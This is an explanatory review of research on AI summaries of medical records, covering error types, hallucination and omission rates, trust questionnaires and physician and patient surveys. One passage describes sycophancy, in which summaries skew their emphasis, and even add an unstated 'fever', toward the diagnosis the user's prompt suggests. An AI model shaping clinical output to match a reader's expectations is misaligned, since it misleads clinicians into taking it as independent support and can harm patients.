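# Clinician and patient trust in AI summaries of medical records: what surveys and trials find

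## What an AI summary of a medical record is, and how it can be wrong

An AI summary of a medical record, or record summary, is a short text written from a patient's existing notes by a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained to produce text. Doctors, nurses and patients read it instead of the full notes or before them. Several American health systems now use such tools daily. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) lists Stanford's ChatEHR, Penn Medicine's Chart Hero and the chart summary built into Epic's record software. Trust matters because the reader has usually not read the notes and so cannot tell from the summary alone whether it is right.

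An electronic health record contains coded entries, which use standard codes for things like diagnoses, and free text, which includes the visit notes, letters and phone messages that staff type. Software can sort and search the codes, but somebody has to read the free text, which holds most of the information, as Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*.

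Medical records can be too long for clinicians to read in the time they have. In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes on file at 730,968 emergency visits in one American health system. In 2006, when the system's electronic record was new, the median patient had 5 notes and 1,735 words on file. By 2022 the medians were 359 notes and 58,662 words, and nearly one chart in five was longer than *Moby Dick*. The count leaves out laboratory and radiology reports and everything from other hospitals. An emergency doctor who sees three new patients an hour has 20 minutes for each, and can spend only a small part of that reading. General practice has the same problem on a smaller scale. Shemtob and colleagues found that GPs took a median of seven minutes to read just ten consultations.

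### Kinds of summary

Clinicians use a chart summary before or during a visit. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025) describes one at NYU Langone Health in New York that appears when the clinician opens the patient's chart. A discharge summary is a more formal document that records, for the patient and the next doctor, what happened in hospital and what must happen next. Its narrative section, the hospital course summary, takes the most judgment to write and is the section developers most often use an LLM to produce. Summaries for patients cover the same material in plainer words, but patients may have no way to check them.

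Unlike a tool that summarises a medical record, an AI scribe records a consultation and drafts a note from the conversation, so its source is one visit rather than years of notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of voice tools in dentistry and wider healthcare, separates transcription, which aims to capture faithfully what people said, from the later step of choosing what belongs in the note and what can safely be left out. That later step is summarising, so the two tasks overlap. Much of the research on errors comes from studies of scribes.

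### How a summary gets made

*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of Epic's tool in enough detail to show how it works. Ten physicians at UC San Diego Health tried it in 2024 on the records of recent patients.

The first step is choosing which notes to summarize. The San Diego tool drew on hospital discharge summaries, emergency physicians' notes and outpatient physicians' notes, and users could choose among them. The summary leaves out any information that isn't in the selected notes. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a cancer-care app. Hospital staff marked some summaries down for dosing errors, and the developers then found that the model had never received the medication data the staff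 expected to see.

The software then combines the notes with a prompt, the written instruction to the model. Shemtob and colleagues instructed the model to "summarise the important points into a paragraph of approximately 100 words" for a clinician to read before seeing the patient. The model has to infer what "important" means. Epic's tool used one fixed prompt for every site and specialty. Kahl and colleagues think this caused some of the omissions in its summaries, since an emergency physician and a family doctor look for different information.

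The notes and prompt must also fit within the model's length limit, which is measured in tokens, units of text slightly shorter than a word on average. The San Diego tool allowed 8,192 tokens for the notes and summary together. The median chart in Patterson's emergency departments was 98,308 tokens, twelve times that limit. The San Diego physicians mentioned the limit 27 times in their comments, and one of them got a summary of only two notes. Newer models have largely removed this obstacle. Kahl and colleagues cite a limit of 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5.1, enough for more than three-quarters of Patterson's charts in full, but they warn that longer inputs cost more and can make the model's output worse.

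The model produces a draft within seconds, and a clinician then reviews it. For a chart summary, the review may consist only of deciding whether to open the notes. The San Diego physicians were responsible for verifying what they read and would have been liable for acting on an error. Clinicians edit scribe notes more because these go into the record. Most of the GPs in *Ambient scribe in general practice* had to review and adjust nearly every draft.

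### Four kinds of error

Suppose a GP is about to see a 71-year-old woman. Her record (an invented one, far shorter than any real one) holds these entries:

- **Coded entries:** atrial fibrillation, type 2 diabetes, apixaban, metformin.
- **4 March, GP visit:** Dizzy on standing for two weeks. Low blood pressure. Stopped ramipril.
- **20 March, emergency department:** Ten minutes of slurred speech, now gone. Normal scan. Possible TIA. Needs stroke clinic within a week.
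- **2 April, phone call:** Missed the stroke clinic, wants a new date. Hay fever has started again.

A TIA is a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, often a warning of a stroke. The GP sees this summary:

> The patient is a 71-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation and type 2 diabetes. She takes apixaban and metformin. Her GP stopped ramipril in March because of dizziness. She had a TIA on 20 March, with a normal scan. She has never smoked. She has hay fever.

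The missing stroke clinic appointment is an omission, a clinically relevant fact in the record that the summary leaves out. "She has never smoked" is a fabrication, since nothing in the record supports it. The TIA is a distortion, a fact from the record that the summary changes, in this case by dropping the word "possible". The hay fever is superfluous content, which is true but not useful to this reader.

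Real distortions resemble the invented one. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives the example of a "possible drug reaction" that becomes a "drug allergy" in an otherwise fluent and largely accurate text. In the study by Shemtob and colleagues, GPT-4 wrote that a patient's dose of a diabetes drug was raised because their diabetes control was worsening. The doctor had raised it because the patient tolerated the lower dose, and the relevant blood test had not yet been done. A San Diego physician found that a summary had changed a cardiologist's description of a narrowed heart valve from "severe" to "moderate". Another San Diego summary included superfluous content, listing bunions and chicken pox for a patient having a colonoscopy.

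Researchers classify these errors in different ways. "Hallucination", the most common term in the literature, always includes fabrication and often includes distortion.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

The GP in the example can catch three of the four faults with modest effort. The hay fever is clearly irrelevant, and the GP can ask the patient whether she smokes and check the note of 20 March, which contains the word "possible". The fourth fault, leaving out the missed appointment, is harder to catch because nothing in the summary points to it. Lin and colleagues explain that a reviewer can check each statement in a summary against the record, but an omission leaves no statement to check. To find one, the reviewer must go through the chart, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them, which is the work the summary was supposed to save.

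Automatic checkers also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave AI models pairs of consultation notes, one sound and one with a single planted error, and measured how often the models scored the flawed note lower. Guessing would give 0.5. Eight checker designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when the error was added or altered text, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was a missing fact. Doctors may be better at this. Fox and colleagues cite another planted-error study in which reviewing physicians caught omissions about as often as other mistakes. But those physicians had set out to review, and a clinician who reads a summary because there is no time to read the notes is less able to notice what is missing.

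Nobody knows how many omissions readers miss. The San Diego physicians commented on 147 summaries, and 46 of their comments were about missing information, while 5 were about hallucinated or wrong information. Lin and colleagues searched for omissions more systematically, using software to pick out sentences in the notes that looked important and had no counterpart in an AI-written hospital course summary. Two clinicians then judged the top ten candidates for each of 25 admissions. Counting every omission that at least one clinician confirmed as clinically meaningful, the average was 5.6 per summary. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, because a whole hospital stay leaves more to omit and one clinician's vote was enough. But if ordinary readers overlook many omissions, one would expect a systematic search to find more per summary, as this one did.

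Readers also differ on what counts as an omission. Lizarazo Jimenez, Claros and colleagues interviewed ten patients and eight clinicians in England for *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* (2025). The patients wanted summaries to include their daily routines, social support, recent stresses and wishes about care. AI summaries tend to leave these out and focus on biology.

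### Accurate wording, misleading emphasis

In the invented case, a summary could be accurate in every word and still open with the dizziness and leave the slurred speech to its last clause. Katherine Goodman, Paul Yi and Daniel Morgan raised this problem early, in a January 2024 viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA titled *AI-generated clinical summaries require more than accuracy*. EHRIntelligence's *Safeguards Needed for Generative AI EHR Data Summarization* recounts their examples. Goodman asked ChatGPT-4 to summarise a few de-identified clinical documents. Running the same prompt again on the same discharge documents produced summaries that listed different conditions and emphasised different parts of the history.

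Small changes to the prompt also altered summaries in clinically meaningful ways. Summaries of a hypothetical patient's earlier admissions differed depending on whether the prompt mentioned a worry about a heart attack or about pneumonia. The viewpoint calls this sycophancy, a model's tendency to fit its output to what the user seems to expect. A doctor who suspects pneumonia gets a summary that leans towards pneumonia, and may take it as independent support. In another example, a chest X-ray report mentioned chills and a dry cough, and the summary added the word "fever", which was not in the report but completes the familiar picture of pneumonia.

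The viewpoint uses examples from a handful of documents and does not measure what readers did with the summaries. Its suggestion that different emphasis could lead to different decisions rests on older evidence that framing sways clinicians, and Goodman called for clinical studies to test it. The examples still show that counting false statements would miss skewed emphasis.

### How researchers count errors

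In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) reported two error rates that later papers often quote. The framework is for "medical text summarisation", but the study tested notes made from consultations, which is the work of an AI scribe. The researchers all worked for Tortus AI, which has a product of this kind. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and workflows, each on 25 transcripts, mainly of mock GP consultations. Two doctors compared every note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was classed as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

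| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of errors) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |
| Errors per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The last two rows come from dividing by the 450 notes. They are a fairer comparison than the headline percentages, which have different denominators. The omission rate is a share of the sentences in the transcript, and it looks low because many of those sentences are greetings and small talk that no note needs. Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely than an omission to be major, but omissions were so much more frequent that the average note had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

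A small error rate per sentence also adds up over a whole summary. If each sentence has a 1.5% chance of containing an error, a 20-sentence summary has about a 26% chance of containing at least one, because the chance that all 20 sentences are correct is 0.985^20, or about 74%. The notes in the study averaged 29 sentences, and at an error rate of 1.47% per sentence, the same calculation gives 35%.

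This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. One of the 18 experiments, in which the model extracted a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. When errors cluster, fewer summaries contain any, but those that do contain more of them. A 20-sentence summary with errors in 1.5% of sentences has 0.3 errors on average. If errors always came in threes, one summary in ten would be faulty, compared with one in four if errors were independent.

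Other researchers count faulty summaries directly. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, Williams and colleagues checked GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits and found hallucinations in 42%, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. Only 33% were free of all three. Most of the hallucinations were invented follow-up advice or concerned details that the hospital had removed for privacy. The 42% is closer to the earlier rate of 1.47% of sentences than it looks, because by the calculation above that rate amounts to roughly 35% of notes. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a 2026 checklist for reporting such studies, gives a range of 1.47% to 61.6% for published hallucination rates, and differences in what the studies count must explain part of that range.

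Both studies tested versions of GPT-4 that are now several generations old, but newer products also make errors. A 2026 census reported by Fox and colleagues tested three commercial AI scribes on the same 142 consultations. Of the 565 resulting notes, 31.3% had at least one verified failure, most often missing or incorrect allergy or medication information. The share was 24.8% when invented identity details and dates were excluded, since a real patient record would have supplied them.

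Doctors' own notes are the natural comparison for AI summaries, and they also contain errors and omissions. Asgari and colleagues cite an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. When they had clinicians write notes from transcripts, the clinicians hallucinated slightly more than the model but omitted less.

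## How questionnaires measure trust in AI summaries

Most evidence on whether people trust AI summaries comes from questionnaires, and researchers use the word "trust" for answers to quite different questions. These can include whether a clinician thinks a summary looks accurate, finds the tool useful, plans to keep using it, or sometimes skips the notes because of it.

### Trust and its relatives

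Trust is a person's willingness to depend on a summary whose errors could do harm. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar definition from research on automation, in which trust is an attitude that applies only when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The table uses invented questions to compare trust with four other things that are often called trust.

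| Concept | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Trust | Would you depend on this summary when deciding on treatment? |
| Perceived accuracy | Are the facts in this summary correct? |
| Acceptance | Is the summary tool useful and easy to use? |
| Intention to use | Do you plan to use the tool in your clinic next month? |
| Reliance | Did the clinician act on the summary without opening the notes? |

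One reader can give very different answers to these questions. The GP with the summary of the 71-year-old woman's record might judge every line accurate and still not trust it, because she knows it could omit an appointment without sign. She might find the tool useful for routine visits and intend to keep using it. She might also rely on it for the stroke question despite her doubts, because the next patient is waiting.

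Self-confidence helps explain how people can rely on a system they don't much trust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust scales, describes a pair of questions, one about trust in the system and one about confidence in doing the task oneself. The idea is that people hand the task over when they trust the system more than they trust themselves to do it. A doctor with modest trust in a summary may still rely on it because she is even less confident that she can read 300 notes in ten minutes.

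Reliance is behaviour, so the best way to measure it is to watch what people do. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) measured both reliance and trust. In the study, 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 short invented cases with AI recommendations, 11 of which were wrong. They accepted or rejected each recommendation, earning points for the right choice, and rated their trust from 1 to 7. Their trust ratings averaged about 0.8 points lower for wrong advice than for correct advice, but they still accepted the wrong advice in 374 of 748 instances. The trust ratings alone could have given the impression that these clinicians were good at resisting bad advice.

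The trust score in that experiment averaged answers about trust with answers about how transparent the recommendation seemed and how likely the participant was to act on it, which is closer to intention. *Trust and anxiety as primary drivers of digital health acceptance*, a study of digital health in multiple sclerosis, also mixes trust with another concept. One of its trust items, "I trust that AI-based health apps analyze my health data accurately", measures perceived accuracy.

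### When high trust is good news

The share of clinicians who say they trust AI summaries doesn't show whether the summaries deserve that trust. Suppose two hospitals use different summary tools, and 5 in 100 summaries omit something important at the first hospital, compared with 40 in 100 at the second. If 80% of clinicians at each hospital say they trust the summaries, the survey results are identical, but clinicians at the second hospital are more likely to be misled. A training programme that raised trust from 60% to 80% would be an improvement at the first hospital, but at the second it would put more clinicians at risk of relying on incomplete summaries.

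Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the system can do. In *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025) write that people who trust a system too much become complacent and misuse it, while people who trust it too little leave a good tool unused. Scharowski and colleagues add that active distrust is the right response to a system that performs badly. They cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on how people interact with AI measure distrust.

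A questionnaire alone can't show whether people's trust in AI summaries matches the summaries' accuracy, because that also requires counting the errors. Omissions add to the problem because readers who don't notice that something is missing won't lower their ratings for it. Experiments on appropriate reliance address this by planting errors and counting how often people accept them.

### The main questionnaires

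The simplest instrument is a single question. Ahmad and colleagues, who tested summaries in a cancer-care app, asked hospital staff "Would you trust this summary in a real clinical setting?" The staff had first gone through the patient's data themselves, so their answers are more informative than those of people who had seen only the summary. They also rated accuracy, completeness and other qualities from 1 to 5. The paper concludes that correct, recent content and correct medication drive clinicians' trust most strongly. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence the paper describes is lower ratings for quality, accuracy and relevance when those things went wrong, and those ratings don't measure trust.

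Single questions about trust are quick, but researchers cannot check one answer against others on the same subject, and results are hard to compare when every study uses its own wording. Longer questionnaires let researchers check answers against each other, and standard ones also make results easier to compare across studies.

The Technology Acceptance Model (TAM), which Fred Davis published in 1989, explains people's use of a new technology by their beliefs that it improves their work (perceived usefulness) and takes little effort (perceived ease of use). Researchers reword the questionnaire items for each new technology. *Artificial intelligence readiness and its influencing factors among newly qualified nurses*, for example, includes ease-of-use items such as "Learning to operate AI is very easy for me". Such items probably reveal little about a chart summary that appears automatically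 when the clinician opens the chart.

The Unified Theory of Acceptance and Use of Technology (UTAUT), from 2003, is similar but adds outside influences, such as colleagues' opinions and support from the organisation. Its term for usefulness is "performance expectancy". A typical item, from a study of radiologists titled *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Technostress in Staff Radiologists*, is "I would find the AI software useful for my work". Both models were built to explain whether people accept and intend to use a technology, so researchers who want to measure trust have to add their own questions.

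The Technology Readiness Index measures a person's general attitudes to technology rather than their view of a particular tool. It covers optimism and innovativeness, which draw people towards new technology, and discomfort and insecurity, which hold them back. *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026) reports an Australian survey that used both this index and the Technology Acceptance Model (TAM). An insecurity item in the survey reads, "I worry that AI tools may make errors that put my health at risk". Someone can agree with that statement and still trust a particular summary that their own doctor has checked.

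The most widely used questionnaire about trust itself is the trust-in-automation scale of Jian, Bisantz and Drury (2000). People rate its 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system", and five are unfavourable, such as "I am wary of the system". Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single dimension, which is why many researchers reverse the scores for the unfavourable statements and average all 12.

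Scharowski and colleagues tested whether the scale works for AI by showing 1,485 American adults videos of a chatbot and a self-driving car, one performing well and the other failing. A model with a single trust dimension fitted the answers poorly. One with separate trust and distrust dimensions fitted better, though not well on every measure. The two scores correlated at −0.70, while perfect opposites would correlate at −1. McGrath and colleagues also found two groups of items, but they think negative wording may have produced the split and consider a single score acceptable. Reporting two scores seems safer, since a reader can still combine them.

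McGrath and colleagues also made a three-item version, which asks whether people are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. In their experiments, it distinguished good systems from bad ones about as well as the full scale did, and it predicted people's stated intention to follow the AI's advice.

Jian's scale has been tested for AI more than the alternatives, but nobody in either project rated a record summary. The failures were also easy to see: the bad chatbot said things like "the sky is brown", and the bad car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. We therefore can't learn from these tests how the scale behaves when the fault is a missing fact. TAM, UTAUT and the readiness index are also established, but Scharowski and colleagues warn that any rewording can change what a questionnaire measures and that researchers rarely recheck it. Ahmad and colleagues and Choudhury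 and colleagues each wrote their trust questions for a single study.

Some instruments measure the quality of a summary but not the reader's trust in it. A breast surgery pilot, *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology*, used a modified version of one of these, the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument. A clinician could give a summary high scores on it and still open the notes every time.

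### From answers to scores

A Likert item is a statement that people answer on an ordered scale, usually from strongly disagree to strongly agree. Researchers report either the mean or the percentage who agree, and the two can give different impressions. Suppose three clinics each ask 100 clinicians whether they trust their chart summaries, and score the answers from −2 to +2:

| Answer | Clinic A | Clinic B | Clinic C |
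|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly agree (+2) | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Agree (+1) | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Neutral (0) | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Disagree (−1) | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Strongly disagree (−2) | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| **Mean** | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| **Percentage agreeing** | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Clinic B's mean, for example, is (40 × 2 + 20 × 1 − 20 × 1 − 10 × 2) / 100 = 0.60. All three clinics could report that 60% of their clinicians trust the summaries, but clinic C's mean is slightly negative because most of those who disagree do so strongly. Clinics A and B have the same percentage and the same mean, so only the full distribution shows that 30 people disagree at B and none at A.

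Some papers convert a mean score into a percentage, which readers can easily mistake for the share of clinicians who responded favourably. *Using clinical simulation to evaluate a video telehealth consultation summary application* reports an average acceptance score of 74%, or a mean of 3.7 out of 5, for clinicians who tried a tool for summarising video consultations. Their score for performance expectancy was 60%, or a mean of 3.0, which is neutral on the usual scale of 1 to 5 and does not indicate a majority in favour.

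The Net Promoter Score comes from business, where companies use it to measure customer loyalty. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rate how likely they are to recommend a product. Those who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and those who answer 0 to 6 are detractors. The score is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, so it can range from −100 to +100. If 30% are promoters and 45% are detractors, the score is −15. The score is 0 if everyone answers 8 and −100 if everyone answers 6.

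These cut-offs make the score unstable in small groups. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026) surveyed hospital clinicians at the Mayo Clinic near the start and at the end of a two-month trial of ChatGPT. The score fell from +20 (45% promoters minus 25% detractors) to +11.8, even though the median rating rose from 7.5 to 8. Only 17 people answered the second survey, so one of them switching from promoter to detractor would have lowered the score by 11.8 points, to zero.

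When a questionnaire has several items, researchers usually report Cronbach's alpha, which indicates how closely the answers go together. In its standardised form it depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation, r:

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Three items with an average correlation of 0.8 have a Cronbach's alpha of (3 × 0.8) / (1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 0.92. Researchers commonly treat an alpha above 0.7 as acceptable. Adding items raises alpha even if the average correlation stays the same. With an average correlation of 0.4, three items give an alpha of 0.67 and twelve give 0.89.

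A high alpha does not show that the items measure trust. Three questions about whether a summary's facts are correct would probably have a high alpha, but they would measure perceived accuracy. In the experiment by Choudhury and colleagues, the score that combined trust, transparency and likelihood of acting had alphas from 0.87 to 0.96.

A high alpha also doesn't show that the items measure only one thing. A questionnaire could have six trust items and six distrust items, with a correlation of 0.8 between items in the same group and zero between items in different groups. A person's trust would then be unrelated to her distrust, but the average correlation over all 66 pairs of items would be 0.36, and alpha for the whole questionnaire would still be 0.87. McGrath and colleagues argue for a single score on Jian's scale partly because all 12 items together have a high alpha, and this example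 weakens that argument. Alpha also doesn't measure whether the summaries deserve the trust.

### How the question changes the answer

Two surveys from 2026 show how much depends on the question. Neither concerns summaries. Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, surveyed 57 intensive care and emergency clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta about AI that helps with clinical decisions, such as choosing antibiotics or predicting sepsis. They asked whether the clinicians would trust it for four kinds of patient:

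| Patient | Clinicians who somewhat or strongly trusted AI |
|---|---|
| Stable, on a ward | 43 of 57 (75%) |
| Deteriorating, on a ward | 27 of 57 (47%) |
| In the emergency department, not yet diagnosed | 25 of 57 (44%) |
| Critically ill, in intensive care | 25 of 57 (44%) |

The same people answered all four questions, so the drop can't be due to a different mix of clinicians. The survey would have found that three-quarters of clinicians trust AI if it had asked only about stable patients, but a minority if it had asked only about intensive care. On a more general item, 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

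Answers again became more mixed when the questions were more specific. Darla and colleagues took five of the clinicians through an imagined case of septic shock. They were sceptical of AI for routine steps, such as giving the first fluids, and more open to it for complicated ones, such as choosing drugs to raise blood pressure. Five people are too few to overturn the survey result, but perhaps clinicians think of the harm a mistake could do when they read "critically ill", and of how useful some help would be when they face a hard decision.

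The survey also had a three-item trust scale, with an alpha of 0.74. On one item, 79% agreed that understanding AI's outputs increases trust. A clinician who distrusts every AI tool she has seen could also agree with this, so agreement doesn't show that a respondent trusts AI.

Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, asked patients to rate doctors as well as AI, so the two sets of ratings can be compared. Their respondents were 110 men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer instead of treating it immediately. On a scale from 0 (do not trust at all) to 10 (completely trust), the median was 8 for urologists and 6 for AI in healthcare. Radiologists and pathologists also got 8, and AI trained to read prostate scans or biopsies got 7. When each man's rating of radiologists was compared with his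 rating of AI, the median difference was zero, so at least half the men rated the AI as high as radiologists or higher.

With a scale like this, the percentage who "trust" AI depends on which scores the researcher counts as trust. If trust means a score of 7 or more, 42% of the men trusted AI in healthcare, but the figure rises to 89% if it means 4 or more. It is also unclear whether an 8 for a urologist and a 6 for AI measure the same kind of trust. Beger (2025), in *Not someone, but something*, argues that trust in a clinician is personal and depends partly on someone being answerable, while trust in AI is closer to confidence in a design.

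In this survey, too, respondents' trust in AI did not match what they said they would do with its advice. When Chai and colleagues described an AI recommending treatment, fewer than one man in twenty rejected the advice outright, but none would follow it without checking further. The three ratings of AI were internally consistent (alpha = 0.92), but the team wrote the questionnaire for this study, and the paper lists its lack of validation as a limitation.

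### Who answers

People who volunteer for a survey about AI may like it more than their colleagues do, or feel more strongly about it, for or against. Darla and colleagues recruited through mailing lists, posters, meetings and word of mouth, so they don't know how many clinicians saw the invitation and cannot give a response rate. Their 95% confidence interval for trust with stable patients, 63% to 85%, allows for chance but not for self-selection. The clinicians who tried chart summaries in the study by Silberlust and colleagues were also volunteers, and had joined digital projects before.

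Chai and colleagues recruited patients mainly through a newsletter with about 2,700 subscribers. They received 149 responses, including some from people outside the group they analysed, and estimated a response rate of 5.5%. Two patient organisations also advertised the survey, so the true rate was probably lower. They warn that newsletter readers who are comfortable online and well informed about their health may be more accepting of AI than most patients, which could skew the results.

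Researchers can recruit participants more easily through online panels, whose members are paid to take surveys, but it is harder to verify who those participants are. Choudhury and colleagues recruited nurses and physicians through a panel, and nobody checked their licences. Online samples, including panels, also tend to overrepresent some groups. In the Australian survey by Zhou and colleagues, 71% of participants had a university degree.

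Results can change substantially when participants drop out before the last questionnaire. *DR. INFO at the Point of Care* (Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI assistant that answers doctors' medical questions. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes it. Of the 29 participants, 16 completed the final form. Thirteen of those were promoters and none were detractors, which gives a Net Promoter Score of 81. If the other 13 participants had all been passives, the score would have been 45, and if they had all been detractors, it would have been zero. The worst case is unlikely, because the participants who skipped the final form had given the tool daily ratings almost as high as those who completed it. For time saved, their ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for those who completed the form.

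## What national surveys of doctors, patients and the public report

National surveys mostly cover AI in healthcare as a whole, and few mention record summaries. The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of doctors in the United States, asked about them in 2026, but only to find out how many doctors use them. Surveys of patients and the public cover similar tasks, such as taking notes and explaining test results, so they give indirect evidence about summaries.

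### Doctors in the United States

The AMA surveyed 1,692 physicians between 15 January and 2 February 2026. The full results, in its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), show a lower figure for actual use than the headline of the AMA's news article, "More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally".

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI for at least one task in their practice | 38% | 48% | 72% |
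| Not sure which AI tools their practice offers | not separated | 18% | 9% |
| No AI use | 62% | 34% | 19% |

The AMA's headline figure of 81%, labelled "awareness or use", combines doctors who use AI with those who don't know what their practice has. The share who use AI, 72%, is still nearly double the 2023 figure, though the list of tasks doctors could choose from grew from 15 to 17 for 2026, which may have raised it slightly.

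Of the 1,342 physicians who answered the question about specific tasks, 28% said they use AI to generate chart summaries, up from 12% in 2024, and 39% said they use it to summarise medical research and standards of care, up from 13%. A chart summary covers one patient's record, such as which blood thinner the patient takes and since when, while a research summary might cover recent trials of blood thinners. Research summaries are the most common use of AI among the doctors surveyed, so the claim that doctors mainly use AI "for summaries" is true but is weak evidence about their use of it with medical records.

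More doctors are enthusiastic about AI chart summaries than have adopted them. The AMA reports that 57% to 58% of doctors were enthusiastic about chart summaries and about AI documentation of visits and billing, while 28% had adopted each. It also reports that 64% already used chart summaries or expected to within the year. That figure excludes doctors who rated chart summaries as having little relevance to their work, so it does not predict that use among all doctors will rise from 28% to 64%.

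These usage figures do not measure trust. A doctor may use chart summaries because she has found them reliable, or because her hospital's software displays one whenever she opens a record. The AMA did not ask how often doctors who use summaries also open the notes.

Its questions about what would help doctors adopt AI come closer. Of the doctors surveyed, 88% said validation of safety and effectiveness was important, and 86% said the same of assurances about data privacy. Their top priorities for regulation were clear rules on who is liable for errors and monitoring of products after release. All of these questions were about AI in general. Doctors would also probably call validation important whether or not they already trusted these tools, so the 88% figure doesn't distinguish between the two groups. For chart summaries, validation would have to count omissions as well as false statements.

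In the survey, 40% of physicians said they were equally excited and concerned about AI, and 76% said it gives them an advantage in caring for patients, up from 65% in 2023. The 40% and 76% add up to 116%, so if the same physicians answered both questions, at least 16% had mixed feelings about AI but still saw an advantage in using it. Physicians' strongest concerns were about patient privacy and the relationship between patient and doctor. Most (88%) were also at least mildly concerned about losing skills, especially those with less than ten years in practice.

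### Hospital doctors in the UK

British physicians' most common concern about AI is the risk of error. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP), a professional body for hospital doctors, emailed a survey to 18,808 of its UK members and fellows in June 2025. Of the 541 who answered a question on concerns, 73% ticked the risk of error, well ahead of liability (54%), loss of skills (52%), bias (48%) and the difficulty of knowing how an AI system reaches its output (47%). The RCP reports that the 73% named error as their "biggest concern", but the percentages for all the concerns add up to about 400%, so respondents must have ticked four each on average, without necessarily ranking error first.

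At most 582 doctors, about 3% of those invited, answered any one question, so self-selection may have skewed the results. Seven in ten respondents supported wide use of AI tools in the NHS, and 54% expected AI to improve the quality of care, while 9% expected it to make care worse. Many doctors both support AI and worry about its errors.

Many of them had little experience with AI. Only 37% used it in clinical practice at least once a month, and another 33% used it "rarely". Counting both groups brings the British figure to 70%, close to the AMA's 72%, so much of the apparent gap between the two countries may depend on whether rare users are counted. Just 8% felt very confident with clinical AI tools, and while 79% said they needed training, only 6% said they had access to any.

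The RCP did not ask about record summaries, but it did ask which clinical tasks AI supported in the doctor's organisation. Of 317 respondents, 29% mentioned tools that draft letters or notes from outpatient consultations (AI scribes), and under 7% mentioned an LLM inside the electronic patient record, where a chart summary tool would normally be. So in mid-2025 few of these doctors can have been thinking of official chart summaries when they ticked "risk of error". Some may have been making their own summaries, as 69% of 305 respondents said they used personal access to ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot for clinical questions, but the results don't show whether any of them pasted in patients' notes.

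### Patients want to be told

Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 American adults in June 2026, using a panel designed to represent the whole adult population. The margin of error was 1.8 percentage points (Pew Research Center, 2026, which also gives the question wording). Pew asked how important it is for providers to tell patients about any use of AI in their care. Of those surveyed, 72% called it extremely or very important, and only 7% called it not too important or not at all important (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*).

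Pew also asked about half of the respondents whether providers should tell patients when AI does particular jobs.

| Task done by AI | Patients should be told | No need | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysing medical scans | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Making a diagnosis | 81% | 10% | 9% |
| Explaining lab results | 80% | 11% | 9% |
| Taking notes during an appointment | 72% | 18% | 9% |
| Ordering prescription refills | 64% | 25% | 10% |
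| Scheduling an appointment | 56% | 33% | 10% |

The list does not include summarising a patient's record. But more than half want to know even when AI books the appointment, and a chart summary can affect care much more directly, so a majority would probably want to know about chart summaries too. The figure might be near the 72% for note-taking, but that is a guess.

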